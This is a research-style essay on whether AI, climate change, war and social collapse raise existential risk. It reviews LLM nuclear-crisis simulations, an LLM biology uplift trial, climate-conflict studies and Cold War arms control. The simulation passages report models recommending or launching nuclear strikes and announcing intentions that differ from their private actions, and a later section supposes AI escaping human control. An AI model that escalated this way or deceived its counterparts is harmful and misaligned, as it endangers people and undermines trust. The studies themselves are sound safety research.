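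*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) is the largest of these tests. International relations experts wrote its 151 scenarios, 76 of which concerned a crisis or conflict that might escalate. In those 76, each of eight models had to recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force. Two Chinese models had the lowest and highest rates of recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use, ERNIE 4.5 at 8 per cent of its answers and GLM-4.7 at 23 per cent. Every model recommended nuclear use itself in less than 2 per cent of its answers.

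The researchers put every question to each model five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models also chose nuclear options more often when advising North Korea (31 per cent of answers) than when advising the United States (10 per cent). Jensen and colleagues do not call this difference bias, because some states do threaten early nuclear use.

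*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) reported far higher rates the same month. Nine models each advised one side in the last round of a strategy game. Only that side had nuclear weapons, and launching them guaranteed victory without retaliation. GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2 launched in at least 83 per cent of runs in every condition. Language affected some of the other models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and none in Japanese when its side was already winning.

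Both studies tested GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2. The models almost never recommended nuclear use in the expert-written scenarios, but they nearly always launched in Touchent's game, where the rules made launching the winning move and the instructions did not mention civilians. The percentages therefore depend on the design of the test as much as on the model.

An earlier paper, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, February 2026), describes a longer simulation in which three models played the leaders of rival nuclear superpowers in 21 games. Every turn, each side announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. The table gives the share of games in which each model reached a given level of escalation.

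| Model | Nuclear alerts or posturing | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of a strategic strike | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model played a side only 14 times, so one game changes its rate by 7 percentage points. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars happened because random accidents in the simulation turned a less extreme choice into a full exchange. Deadlines also strongly affected GPT-5.2, which used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession or surrendering, even when losing.

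Much older models raised similar worries. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, made decisions for simulated nations. All five escalated at first, sometimes suddenly, although peaceful actions were more common and nuclear ones were rare.

For any of this to make a real war more likely, a government would have to consult a model during a crisis, get more aggressive advice than human advisers would give, and act on it. The simulations test only the advice, and most don't compare it with what humans would advise. Payne cites one exception, a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues, which found models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

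Giving models a fixed list of answers can also distort the results. In Jensen and colleagues' main test, many models refused to cooperate with arms control agreements. When the researchers repeated some of those questions and added "none of the above", models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating under certain conditions. A military would also give a model its own instructions and documents, which could change how the model behaves. The studies show that current models are unreliable advisers on nuclear questions, but they don't show that bad advice would lead to war, which is only plausible.

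### War to stop a rival's AI

A state might also start a war to keep a rival from gaining a decisive lead in AI. This argument usually concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match or exceed human abilities across most tasks. If the first state to build AGI could permanently dominate the others, a state that expected to lose the race would have a reason to attack before its rival built it.

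*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, sets out the conditions that would make a preventive attack more or less likely. RAND, an American research organisation, published the analysis as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. It considers three scenarios and concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. It also finds that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on artificial general intelligence than to stop a rival from getting one.

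According to the study, as quoted in the newsletter Import AI, the danger is greatest when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and also expect rapid change and a lasting reward for being first. These beliefs could cause a war even if they were false. A government that exaggerates what AGI will do for its own side, perhaps to win funding, may give its rivals a reason to attack.

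Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope that the threat of attack can create stability, and call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) explain in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that it is modelled on mutually assured destruction. Any state that made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI would face sabotage by its rivals, and because every state would know this, none would try.

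The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weakest on when to act. A missile launch is a distinct event that sensors can detect, whereas AI progress is gradual and mostly hidden inside companies. According to the essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. The threat of attack might also encourage a state to hurry, and it could reach superintelligence before anyone could stop it. MAIM would leave both sides ready to start a war under conditions that neither could define. It also relies on states attacking to prevent a rival's monopoly, which is less likely than attacking to preserve one, according to the RAND study.

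*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) offers an alternative to threats of sabotage. It recommends that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter AI-enabled weapons, so that losing the race would be less disastrous and a rival would gain less by attacking.

Preventive war over AI is speculative, but a small increase in its probability could matter. In the worked example where war triples the AI risk, if competition over AGI added 2 percentage points to the chance of a great power war, the overall AI risk would rise by 0.25 percentage points, or two and a half times Ord's estimate of the existential risk from nuclear war.

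### Engineered pandemics

On Ord's figures, a link from AI to engineered pandemics would matter more for existential risk than a direct link to nuclear war. If AI doubled the 5 per cent chance of a full-scale nuclear war, it would add only 0.1 percentage points of direct existential risk, although the war could kill billions of people. If AI increased the risk from engineered pandemics by a tenth, it would add about 0.3 points.

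The concern is that language models could give unskilled people help they would otherwise need from an expert. Models do well in written tests of biological knowledge, but these tests do not measure the manual skills that laboratory work also requires. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) therefore ran a randomised trial in a physical laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that modelled part of the process of making a virus. Of these, 77 could use leading language models as well as the internet, and 76 could use only the internet. The models ran without the safety classifiers that can block dangerous requests.

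Four of the people with language models (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of those without (6.6 per cent). With so few completions, the trial could not measure the effect precisely. The results are compatible with models making completion anywhere from about a quarter as likely to more than two and a half times as likely.

Other measures suggest a modest benefit. The group with language models had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, and for 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more people in that group than in the other reached the step. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range, from 0.74 to 2.62, includes 1, which would mean no effect.

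The trial tested models from mid-2025, and developers have since released much more capable ones. How well the result applies to newer models depends on what held the novices back. On one task, the models often gave incorrect technical details, which newer models may get right. But both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single language model, which suggests that they also needed to see how to do the manual work. Better written answers may not help much with that. The trial also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who already have the manual skills and might benefit more from help with planning. Nobody has shown that AI makes an engineered pandemic more likely, but the link is plausible, and evidence about older models isn't enough to dismiss it.

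### Rivalry, information and cyber attack

All these links involve particular weapons or future systems. A few months before the release of ChatGPT, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) proposed more broadly, in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, that AI already in use could increase existential risk by changing the balance of power between states, companies and citizens, and by damaging information security.

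American officials and commentators have warned that China might overtake the United States in AI. Such warnings can create the sense of an arms race whether or not they are accurate. Governments that believe they are in a race may cooperate less, neglect safety and invest in autonomous weapons, which could raise the chance of war and take resources away from work on other dangers.

AI could also make a society less able to respond to dangers that AI did not cause, by aiding cyber attacks and disinformation. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen quote a US government commission's claim that AI was deepening the threat from Russian and Chinese use of both. An attack on communications could confuse leaders during a nuclear crisis, and false stories about a vaccine could help a pandemic spread.

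Some of the early steps are no longer in doubt. The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips, and Saalman notes that the Trump administration's 2025 AI plan puts competitiveness ahead of regulation. AI is therefore a source of rivalry between the two countries. The later steps, from rivalry or disinformation to a higher probability of catastrophe, are plausible but not established. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen aimed to identify causal pathways rather than measure them, and they deliberately left out most of AI's benefits, so their paper cannot establish whether current AI increases existential risk on balance.

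### Where AI could reduce the danger

Early-warning systems that use AI might mislead a leader, but they could also prevent false alarms. Hays describes work on AI that would help distinguish missiles from space debris or reflected sunlight. Such a system would make accidental war less likely if it removed more false alarms than it created, but real attacks are so rare that designers must rely heavily on simulated ones to test it.

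AI could also help states check whether others are keeping their promises. Saalman cites a 2018 report from Tsinghua University, which argued that better reconnaissance could give distrustful governments more credible information about each other and that AI could help verify disarmament. In 2022, an academic at Dalian Maritime University also argued for using AI to check compliance with arms control agreements.

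These benefits are plausible, but they depend on the same capability that threatens second-strike forces. Software that counts mobile launchers for a treaty inspector can also locate them for an attacker. A state can search for a rival's launchers without permission, while verification usually requires both sides to agree on what to count and how to respond to violations.

Disease surveillance is easier to separate from its harmful uses. Software that detects unusual clusters of illness in hospital records could help health officials respond sooner without helping anyone make a pathogen. It would protect people against both natural and engineered outbreaks, provided that laboratories could confirm the warning and governments acted on it. This link between AI and pandemic risk is also plausible, though early warning would help less if someone released a pathogen in many cities at once.

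## Does climate change or social collapse make other catastrophes more likely?

Climate change could make other catastrophes more likely by causing wars, weakening the governments that deal with danger, or pushing states towards risky remedies. Researchers know most about its effect on war, but nearly all their evidence comes from violence within countries, not from the wars between great powers that matter most for existential risk.

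### Climate and armed conflict

Many statistical studies compare violence in the same place in hotter and cooler years, or in wetter and drier ones. *Climate and Conflict* (Burke, Hsiang and Miguel, 2015) pooled such studies and estimated that conflict between groups rises by 11.3 per cent for each standard deviation of extra heat. About one year in six is at least one standard deviation hotter than normal. Many regions could warm by two to four standard deviations by 2050, so the estimate implied roughly 23 to 45 per cent more group conflict there.

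Critics thought that such averages were misleading. Buhaug, Nordkvelle and colleagues (2014), in *One effect to rule them all*, had already objected to how an earlier review by Hsiang and Burke selected and combined studies. They reworked the analysis and found mixed and inconclusive results. Hsiang and his colleagues replied by alleging five errors. Buhaug and Vestby (2014), in *Climate and conflict*, conceded a minor coding mistake but maintained their main objection, that the averaging method treats every study as a measurement of one common effect. If drought affects cattle raiding differently from how heat affects civil war, the average may describe neither effect.

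*New Evidence on the Economics of Climate and Conflict* (2024) reports smaller average effects than earlier estimates, based on a much larger set of studies. Burke, Hsiang and Miguel summarise that work in *Climate change and conflict* and project that warming will increase group conflict by 4.9 to 9.8 per cent by 2050. This is less than a quarter of the increase implied by the 2015 figure, although the two sets of estimates may not measure exactly the same thing.

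Experts from both sides of the dispute, including Burke and Buhaug, also worked together on an assessment, *Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict* (Mach, Kraan and colleagues, 2019). Eleven leading researchers each gave six to eight hours of interviews and then met for two days. Their best estimates were that climate had influenced between 3 and 20 per cent of the risk of armed conflict within countries over the past century. They ranked poverty, weak states, inequality between groups and a recent history of violence as much more important.

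The experts judged that climate had substantially increased the risk in about 5 per cent of past conflicts. They gave a 13 per cent probability that about 2°C of warming would substantially increase conflict risk, and 26 per cent for about 4°C. Individual answers for 4°C ranged from 10 to 50 per cent. The experts had to imagine today's societies in a hotter climate, so these estimates don't account for future changes in wealth or government.

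In this assessment "climate" includes natural droughts and ocean cycles as well as human-caused warming. Hulme, in *Climate, armed conflict and the problem of attribution slippage*, criticises the paper for blurring the two. The distinction matters because cutting emissions would not remove the risk from natural variation.

Bagwell, Dee and colleagues (2026) located more than 500 outbreaks of conflict between 1950 and 2023 and compared them with El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific that changes rainfall around the world. According to Rice University's *Climate patterns may shape where violent conflict risks are amplified*, they found a higher risk of conflict during El Niño, mainly in regions that it makes drier. They found no credible effect where it brings more rain. Justin Mankin, a co-author, cautioned in Inside Climate News' *Some Climate Shocks Can Increase the Likelihood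 of War* that social and economic factors determine the risk of conflict far more than climate does.

The evidence on migration is weaker. The Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *Climate and Conflict* (2025) describes studies that link climate migration to the Syrian civil war and others that suggest such migration leads mostly to protests. *A Systematic Review of Statistical Evidence on Climate-Related Migration, Immobility, and Conflict* (Merschroth, Lohr and colleagues, 2026) found large gaps in the evidence and no general effect of climate-related migration on conflict.

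Governments can also weaken the link between climate and violence without changing the climate. Burke and colleagues describe an Indian programme that guarantees rural people paid work. In places that benefited from it, a poor monsoon had less effect on a long-running rebellion. Irrigation in Indonesia weakened the association between rainfall and violence. A Mexican cash-transfer programme reduced the effect of heat on homicide, but the effect returned to its original level within five years. The dependence is therefore moderate, since warming makes peace harder to keep but doesn't prevent a country from becoming more peaceful.

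### Why great power war is different

Mach and colleagues left wars between countries out of their assessment because different kinds of violence have different causes. A failed harvest can make joining a rebel group more attractive to a farmer who has lost his income. But a great power already has a paid army, and a bad harvest in one province is unlikely to change whether its few leaders decide to use it.

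There are also too few wars between great powers to measure whether climate affects them. Researchers can compare hundreds of civil conflicts across hot and cool years, but great powers have almost never fought each other directly since 1945.

Climate change could still affect great power war less directly. A drought might worsen a civil war that outside powers then join, or a food exporter might ban sales after a bad harvest and cause unrest in countries that depend on it. Ellison (2026), in *El Niño Will Supercharge Shocks Like the Iran War*, argues that a climate shock can amplify the damage from a war already under way. Each of these effects is plausible, but the percentages for civil conflict do not measure them.

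### Climate Endgame and the search for worst cases

In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Luke Kemp and ten colleagues argued that climate scientists had neglected the worst outcomes. They called for research on extreme long-term states of the Earth, mass death and illness, the fragility of societies, and the combination of climate change with other catastrophic threats.

*Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction* (Kemp, 2023) gives some evidence that high levels of warming receive too little attention. In a survey of scientists who write Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reports, more than 60 per cent expected at least 3°C of warming by 2100. Yet fewer than 10 per cent of the mentions of temperature rise in those reports concerned 3°C or more.

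Kemp also uses history to argue that temperature alone does not determine the damage. The Mayan city of Caracol went through two similar droughts. It survived the first with few signs of breakdown, but the second, which came when the city was already suffering from warfare and inequality, coincided with a rapid and lasting crisis. The comparison suggests that climate is most dangerous to a society already in trouble, although we can't tell from one city how often this happens.

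S. J. Beard and colleagues (2021) proposed a framework for tracing such effects through the global system. They described a possible "death spiral" in which failing ecosystems damage food supplies and political order, and the resulting disorder makes the ecosystems harder to protect. Arnscheidt and colleagues, a group that includes Beard and Kemp, later proposed a broader framework in which much of the danger comes from how vulnerable societies are when a hazard strikes.

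The main objection to this work is that it identifies possible paths to catastrophe without estimating how likely they are. A diagram may correctly show that crop failure can cause unrest and that unrest can weaken a government, even if each step has only a one in a hundred chance of happening. Arnscheidt and colleagues acknowledge that their framework is not a complete causal model. Kemp similarly complains that scientific papers that call high levels of warming "existential" or "catastrophic" never explain how the physical effects would lead to mass death.

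Kemp and his colleagues can reply that researchers have to identify a path before they can estimate how likely it is. That is a good reason to fund the research, but not yet a reason to raise or lower Ord's estimate of the risk from climate change.

### When a collapse stops the reflection of sunlight

*Double Catastrophe* (Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra, 2013) describes one combined catastrophe in enough detail to examine step by step. In its scenario, the world has failed to cut its emissions and cools itself by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. This technique, stratospheric aerosol injection, might cost as little as several billion dollars a year. The particles fall out within about five years, so someone has to keep replacing them.

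If people were cooling the planet by spraying particles into the atmosphere, a pandemic or a nuclear war could leave them unable to continue. Temperatures would then climb back towards the level they would have reached without the particles. In computer simulations they rise by about 2°C per decade, ten times the rate of recent warming. If the spraying had been hiding 3°C of warming, most of it could return in about fifteen years.

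The survivors would probably live in isolated farming regions without fuel or fertiliser. People have farmed by hand for most of history, so they might manage in a stable climate. But with the climate changing so fast, they would not know which crops to plant, and might not have the right seeds even if they did. Baum and colleagues cannot rule out human extinction, but they think the survivors might adapt and rebuild.

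The rebound would make a recoverable disaster existential only if several conditions were all met. The probabilities below are invented, and each applies only if the conditions above it have been met.

| Condition | Invented probability |
|---|---|
| Governments use aerosols on a large scale this century | 30% |
| Emissions stay high, so the aerosols hide a great deal of warming | 50% |
| A global collapse occurs while the spraying is under way | 5% |
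| Nobody resumes spraying in time | 50% |
| The rebound prevents a recovery that would otherwise have happened | 10% |

Multiplying these guesses gives about 1 in 2,700, less than half of Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 for climate change as a direct cause. Changing any one guess tenfold would also change the result tenfold.

The third and fourth conditions are hard to meet. If many capable countries supported the spraying, a collapse would have to disable all of them. Baum and colleagues think neither the Second World War nor the First World War combined with the 1918 influenza would have been enough, since both left major industrial countries intact. After a smaller collapse, another country could take over and phase the spraying out gradually. The collapse must also leave enough survivors for the warming to matter. *Economic assessment of SRM under sociopolitical and geophysical tipping dynamics*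 notes that researchers still disagree about how serious a sudden stop would be and how well people could manage it.

Ord's general doubt about double catastrophes applies less strongly here, because the first disaster causes the second. Whether aerosol spraying raises existential risk overall depends on how much danger it removes when nothing interrupts it. Baum and colleagues argue that the decision depends on whether permanent collapse is more likely with the spraying or with unchecked climate change. Cutting emissions reduces both dangers, because it leaves less warming for the aerosols to offset.

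### Nuclear winter and the survivors

A nuclear war could cause social collapse and cool the planet at the same time. The cooling could last for years if fires in bombed cities carried soot into the stratosphere, where there is no rain to wash it out.

Lili Xia and colleagues modelled how nuclear war would affect food production in a 2022 article in *Nature Food*. In their smallest case, a limited war between India and Pakistan puts 5 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, and the world's production of food calories falls by about 7 per cent. In the largest, a full-scale war between the United States and Russia produces 150 million tonnes of soot, and production falls by about 90 per cent within three or four years. They estimated that more than 5 billion people could die in the larger war, and Kemp quotes a similar figure. They assumed that countries would stop trading food, and a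 different response could save many people.

Scientists mainly disagree about how much soot would rise high enough to cause lasting cooling. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory, simulated the fires from a regional nuclear war and found that most of the soot stayed too low to do so. Alan Robock, one of Xia's co-authors, and other critics replied that the simulated area contained much less to burn than the dense cities such a war would hit. Nobody can settle the question by experiment. If Reisner's team is right, distant countries would keep their governments and most of their harvests, and a nuclear war would be much less likely to lead to further catastrophes.

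Baum and colleagues expect that if the war happened while the world was spraying aerosols, soot would cool the planet quickly, and temperatures would then rise quickly as both the soot and the aerosols left the atmosphere. Farmers would have to cope with extreme cold and then with rapid warming.

Hunger would leave survivors of a collapse weaker against a later pandemic, and they would have few hospitals and no vaccine factories. But with little travel between regions, a disease would spread more slowly and might never reach some communities. The greater danger is that surviving communities could be small. A pathogen that killed nine-tenths of today's population would leave about 800 million people, but the same death rate in an isolated community of 2,000 would leave 200, perhaps too few to last. Humanity would die out only if this happened to every community. A second disaster is therefore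 more likely to wipe out a community after a collapse, but it may be less likely to reach all of them. Nobody has good evidence on which effect is larger.

### A collapse would also delay AI

Social collapse would make dangerous technologies harder to build if they need an industrial economy. Advanced AI depends on specialised chip factories, large supplies of electricity and parts from many countries. A collapse severe enough to end global trade would probably stop AI development for decades or longer.

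This changes the earlier calculation of how war affects AI risk. If a great power war triples that risk, but one such war in ten instead ends in a collapse that prevents advanced AI for the rest of the century, the average multiplier is 2.7. If more than two-thirds of great power wars ended in such a collapse, war would on average lower the risk of an AI catastrophe this century.

The lower figure would not be reassuring, because it reflects a disaster that has already happened. It also covers only a hundred years. If the survivors rebuilt an industrial society, they would eventually face the same choices about AI, perhaps after losing most of what people had learned about making it safe.

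A partial collapse might not delay AI much. If one great power collapsed and another kept its chip supply, development could continue with fewer governments able to restrain it. Whether a collapse raises or lowers the risk from AI therefore depends on how far it spreads.

### How far warming could raise the risk from AI

For ordinary climate change to raise the risk from AI, warming must first cause serious economic or political damage. That damage must then make the few governments and companies that control advanced AI more hostile to each other or less able to regulate it. Finally, this hostility or weaker regulation must cause people to lose control of an AI system that they would otherwise have controlled. The evidence for the first step is good, but there is little beyond informed guesswork for the later ones.

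One way climate change could raise AI risk is by making great power war more likely. If warming raised the chance of such a war by 9.8 per cent, the top of the range that Burke and colleagues project for conflict between groups, the 30 per cent chance in the earlier example would become about 33 per cent. The 9.8 per cent figure is probably too high, because the causes of civil conflict apply so little to great powers. The increase would add about 0.4 percentage points to the AI risk if war triples that risk, and about 0.1 if war multiplies it by 1.5. Both results fall within Ord's range of 0.1 to 1 percentage point for all the indirect effects of climate change together.

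Climate change could also increase the risk from AI by weakening governments. Officials who spend their time on floods and food prices may do less to supervise AI companies. But the experts whom Mach and colleagues interviewed thought climate had so far had relatively little effect on how capable states are. The countries that lead in AI are also among the best able to pay for flood defences and imported food. A poorer country might suffer much greater damage with little effect on how anyone builds AI.

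How much either route matters depends on when AI that could escape human control arrives. The world is warming by about 0.2 to 0.3°C per decade, so if such AI arrived in 2040, the climate would be only slightly hotter than today's. Cutting emissions now would change the temperature in 2040 by even less. If the AI arrived in 2090, after 3 or 4°C of warming, the political damage could be much greater, and the figures for civil conflict would be a poor guide to it.

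## Does war stop governments from controlling other dangers?

War could weaken governments' control of dangerous technology much faster than a warmer climate could. In *Great power conflict*, a careers guide from 80,000 Hours, the researcher Stephen Clare describes three ways in which great power rivalry could lead to an existential catastrophe. Tension can make countries less willing to cooperate and push them into racing to build new weapons, even if they never fight. A war can also ruin humanity's prospects directly. Finally, a war can leave the world with worse institutions after the fighting stops. In an earlier version of Clare's model, the third route was instead that survivors would be too weak to withstand another disaster, but he thought this added only about a 1 in 10,000 risk, even if a war happened.

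### Clare's estimates

Clare puts the chance of a great power war by 2100 at about 45 per cent. Over the past 500 years there have been about two such wars per century, or a 2 per cent chance each year. At that rate, the chance of avoiding one from 1945 to 2022 would have been only 21 per cent. So either humanity has been fairly lucky, or something such as nuclear deterrence or trade has made these wars rarer. If they have become rarer, Clare assumes the annual chance fell to 0.4 per cent, which would make the chance of avoiding one over the same period 73 per cent.

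Setting the long peace aside, he thought it 65 per cent likely that the rate had not changed and 35 per cent likely that it had fallen. But the peace is about three and a half times as probable if the rate fell, and taking it into account reverses the two figures. An unchanged rate gives a 79 per cent chance of war over the next 77 years, and the lower rate gives 27 per cent. The weighted average is

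0.35 × 79% + 0.65 × 27% ≈ 45%

This estimate depends heavily on the assumed fall of four-fifths, which nobody has measured. It also treats the years since 1945 as free of great power war, although American and Chinese soldiers fought each other in Korea from 1950 to 1953. Counting Korea would make the lower rate less plausible and raise the estimate. But five forecasters from the group Samotsvety who discussed Clare's figure put the chance at only 23.5 per cent. If the earlier worked example used a 45 per cent chance of war instead of 30 per cent, and war still tripled the risk from AI, ruling out war would reduce that risk by 4.7 percentage points instead of 3.8.

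Clare's estimate for an existential catastrophe caused directly by war is much lower, between 0.05 and 2 per cent over the next century. For the low end, he assumes that conventional fighting, nuclear weapons, biological weapons, AI and weapons nobody has yet invented each contribute a 0.005 per cent chance of extinction, or 0.025 per cent together. The high end starts from a statistical model of wars since 1816 by the political scientist Bear Braumoeller, in which each war has at least a 1 in 3,300 chance of killing everyone. Fifty wars in a century would carry a 1.5 per cent chance of extinction. Clare thinks this is too high because the model extrapolates to a war more than a hundred times larger than the Second World War, so he uses 1 per cent. He then doubles both ends of the range to allow for wars that leave survivors but permanently damage their future.

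This range leaves out catastrophes that war makes more likely by breaking down international coordination, such as the release of a dangerous AI system. Clare also left tension between countries out of his numerical model because he was too unsure of its effects. He thought tension might even reduce some risks, since divided countries try different policies and may invest more in defences. There is therefore no estimate of the effect that matters most for AI governance, and the best evidence about it comes from what governments did during past conflicts.

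### What rivals agreed on during the Cold War

In 1958 the Soviet Union proposed that the World Health Organization eradicate smallpox. An American, D. A. Henderson, led the main campaign from 1967, while American troops were fighting North Vietnam, which the Soviet Union armed. The Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of vaccine, and the United States sent money and staff. The last natural case of smallpox occurred in Somalia in October 1977, while the country was at war with Ethiopia. Wars did cause setbacks. East Pakistan had got rid of smallpox by 1970, but refugees returning after the 1971 war brought it back to what was now Bangladesh, where it lasted until 1975.

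In August 1963, ten months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on how many inspections to allow. All three kept to the ban, but France and China refused to sign it and tested in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. The superpowers moved their tests underground, so the treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout without slowing the arms race.

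The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, when the United States had more than half a million soldiers in Vietnam. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and the nuclear powers promised to negotiate disarmament. The treaty suited both superpowers because other countries gave up more than they did. In August 1968 the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia, and the US Senate put off approving the treaty until the following year. The treaty has mostly held, although India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, North Korea withdrew in 2003, and the nuclear powers have not disarmed. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, while President Kennedy had feared there might be 15 to 25 by the 1970s.

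President Nixon flew to Moscow in May 1972 and signed the first limits on long-range nuclear missiles while American mines were blocking Haiphong harbour, through which Soviet ships supplied North Vietnam. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* (2026) calls this approach "compartmentalized", meaning the two governments negotiated over nuclear weapons separately from their other disputes.

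The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited the gases that destroy the ozone layer. At the time, Soviet troops were fighting Afghan rebels whom the United States armed, and Iran and Iraq were also at war. Every country eventually joined the protocol, and they have phased out nearly 99 per cent of the substances it controls. In the 2010s, factories in eastern China started making one of the banned gases again. Researchers detected the new emissions in air samples and traced them to the region, and emissions fell.

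### What failed

The most ambitious proposal for controlling nuclear weapons failed in peacetime. In 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch asked the United Nations to create an authority that would own the world's uranium mines, run its most dangerous nuclear plants and send inspectors anywhere. The United States would destroy its bombs once these controls worked. The Soviet Union, an American ally the year before, wanted the bombs destroyed first and would not accept the inspectors. It was already working on its own bomb, which it tested in 1949.

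The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 failed in a different way. The United States, still fighting in Vietnam, joined the Soviet Union and many other countries in banning the development and possession of these weapons, but the convention did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union then expanded a secret weapons programme that came to employ tens of thousands of people. The programme prepared smallpox as a weapon while Soviet vaccine was helping to eradicate the disease. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site at Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed tainted meat. 80,000 Hours presents the programme as an effect of international tension, but much of its growth came in the mid-1970s, when relations between the superpowers were unusually good, so the lack of inspections is at least as good an explanation.

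The SALT II treaty, which limited the number of American and Soviet missiles and bombers, is a clearer case of a war blocking an agreement. Presidents Carter and Brezhnev signed it in June 1979. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, Carter asked the Senate to put the treaty aside, and the Senate never approved it. Many senators had opposed it before the invasion, so it might have failed anyway. Even so, both governments broadly kept to its limits until the United States abandoned them in 1986.

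New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, came into force in 2011 and allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads. COVID-19 stopped its inspections in 2020, and they never resumed. In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation and stopped exchanging data. It said it would return only if the United States ended its support for Ukraine and Britain and France joined future talks. However, the *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration* says that both sides promised to keep to the numerical limits. According to the Federation of American Scientists, US officials later found no large-scale breach, though Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of 2024.

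The New START treaty expired on 5 February 2026. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Putin had offered to keep the limits for another year and Trump had called this a good idea, but the United States never formally replied. Six days after the expiry, Russia's foreign minister said that his country would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. The war in Ukraine clearly caused Russia's earlier suspension of the treaty, since Putin himself linked the two. The reasons for the expiry are less clear, because American officials also wanted a new treaty to cover Russia's shorter-range weapons and China's growing arsenal, and China refused to join.

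Rivals may also be less willing than they used to be to keep talks on shared dangers separate from their other disputes. China withdrew from climate talks with the United States in 2022 and from nuclear talks in 2024, both times because of disputes over Taiwan. The climate talks resumed within months. Russian officials now say they will not discuss arms control until relations as a whole improve. If this reluctance lasts, the Cold War agreements will be a poor guide to what rivals can achieve today.

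### What made the difference

The ability to detect cheating and the burden of complying help explain why some of these efforts worked and others did not. Shared danger cannot explain the difference, because all the dangers in these cases threatened both sides.

| Agreement or proposal | Could others detect cheating? | Cost of complying | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox eradication | Yes, outbreaks were visible | Low | Succeeded |
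| Test ban, 1963 | Yes, from a distance | Low, since tests could move underground | Signatories kept to it |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Partly, through inspections | Low for the superpowers, higher for others | Mostly held |
| Montreal Protocol | Yes, from air samples | Moderate, then lower as firms found substitutes | Held |
| Baruch Plan | Only with inspectors in every country | Very high for the Soviet Union | No agreement |
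| Biological Weapons Convention | No | High for a state that wanted the weapons | Soviet Union cheated |
| SALT II | Mostly, by satellite | Low | Not ratified, but broadly observed until 1986 |
| New START | Yes at first, less after 2020 | Low | Limits largely kept until it expired |

War can weaken arms control treaties even when cheating is easy to detect and complying requires little sacrifice. With both SALT II and New START, the governments mostly kept to the limits but lost the legal commitment, and with New START they also lost inspections and regular data. Without that information about a rival, governments tend to plan for the worst.

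Better relations also seem to make more demanding agreements possible. Before 1987 the superpowers never let each other's inspectors into their missile bases. They began to do so as the Cold War wound down, and in 1993 governments signed a chemical weapons treaty that allowed inspections at short notice. This supports the moderate claim that peace makes other dangers easier to control. But good relations were not enough in 2001, when the United States rejected a plan for checking compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention.

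The main negotiators were not fighting each other in any of the eight cases, so India and Pakistan provide a better test. They agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and they have exchanged lists of them every January since 1992, including after they fought in Kashmir in 1999. Their treaty on sharing rivers survived wars in 1965 and 1971, although India suspended it in 2025 after an attack on tourists in Kashmir. Russia and Ukraine also accepted a deal in July 2022 that let Ukraine export grain by sea, but Russia left it after a year. Countries at war can evidently keep narrow agreements that benefit both of them, at least for a while.

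The historical record probably makes cooperation look easier than it is. People remember the treaties that governments signed and rarely hear of talks that a war prevented from starting. There are also few cases, and most involve the same two superpowers, which had decades to learn how to deal with each other. Most importantly, nuclear powers have never fought a long war against each other. The border clashes between China and the Soviet Union in 1969 and between India and Pakistan in 1999 both ended within months. Cold War agreements, such as the one that set up the hotline between Washington and Moscow, show that rivals can make progress, but they are weak evidence of what would be possible during a direct war between the United States and China.

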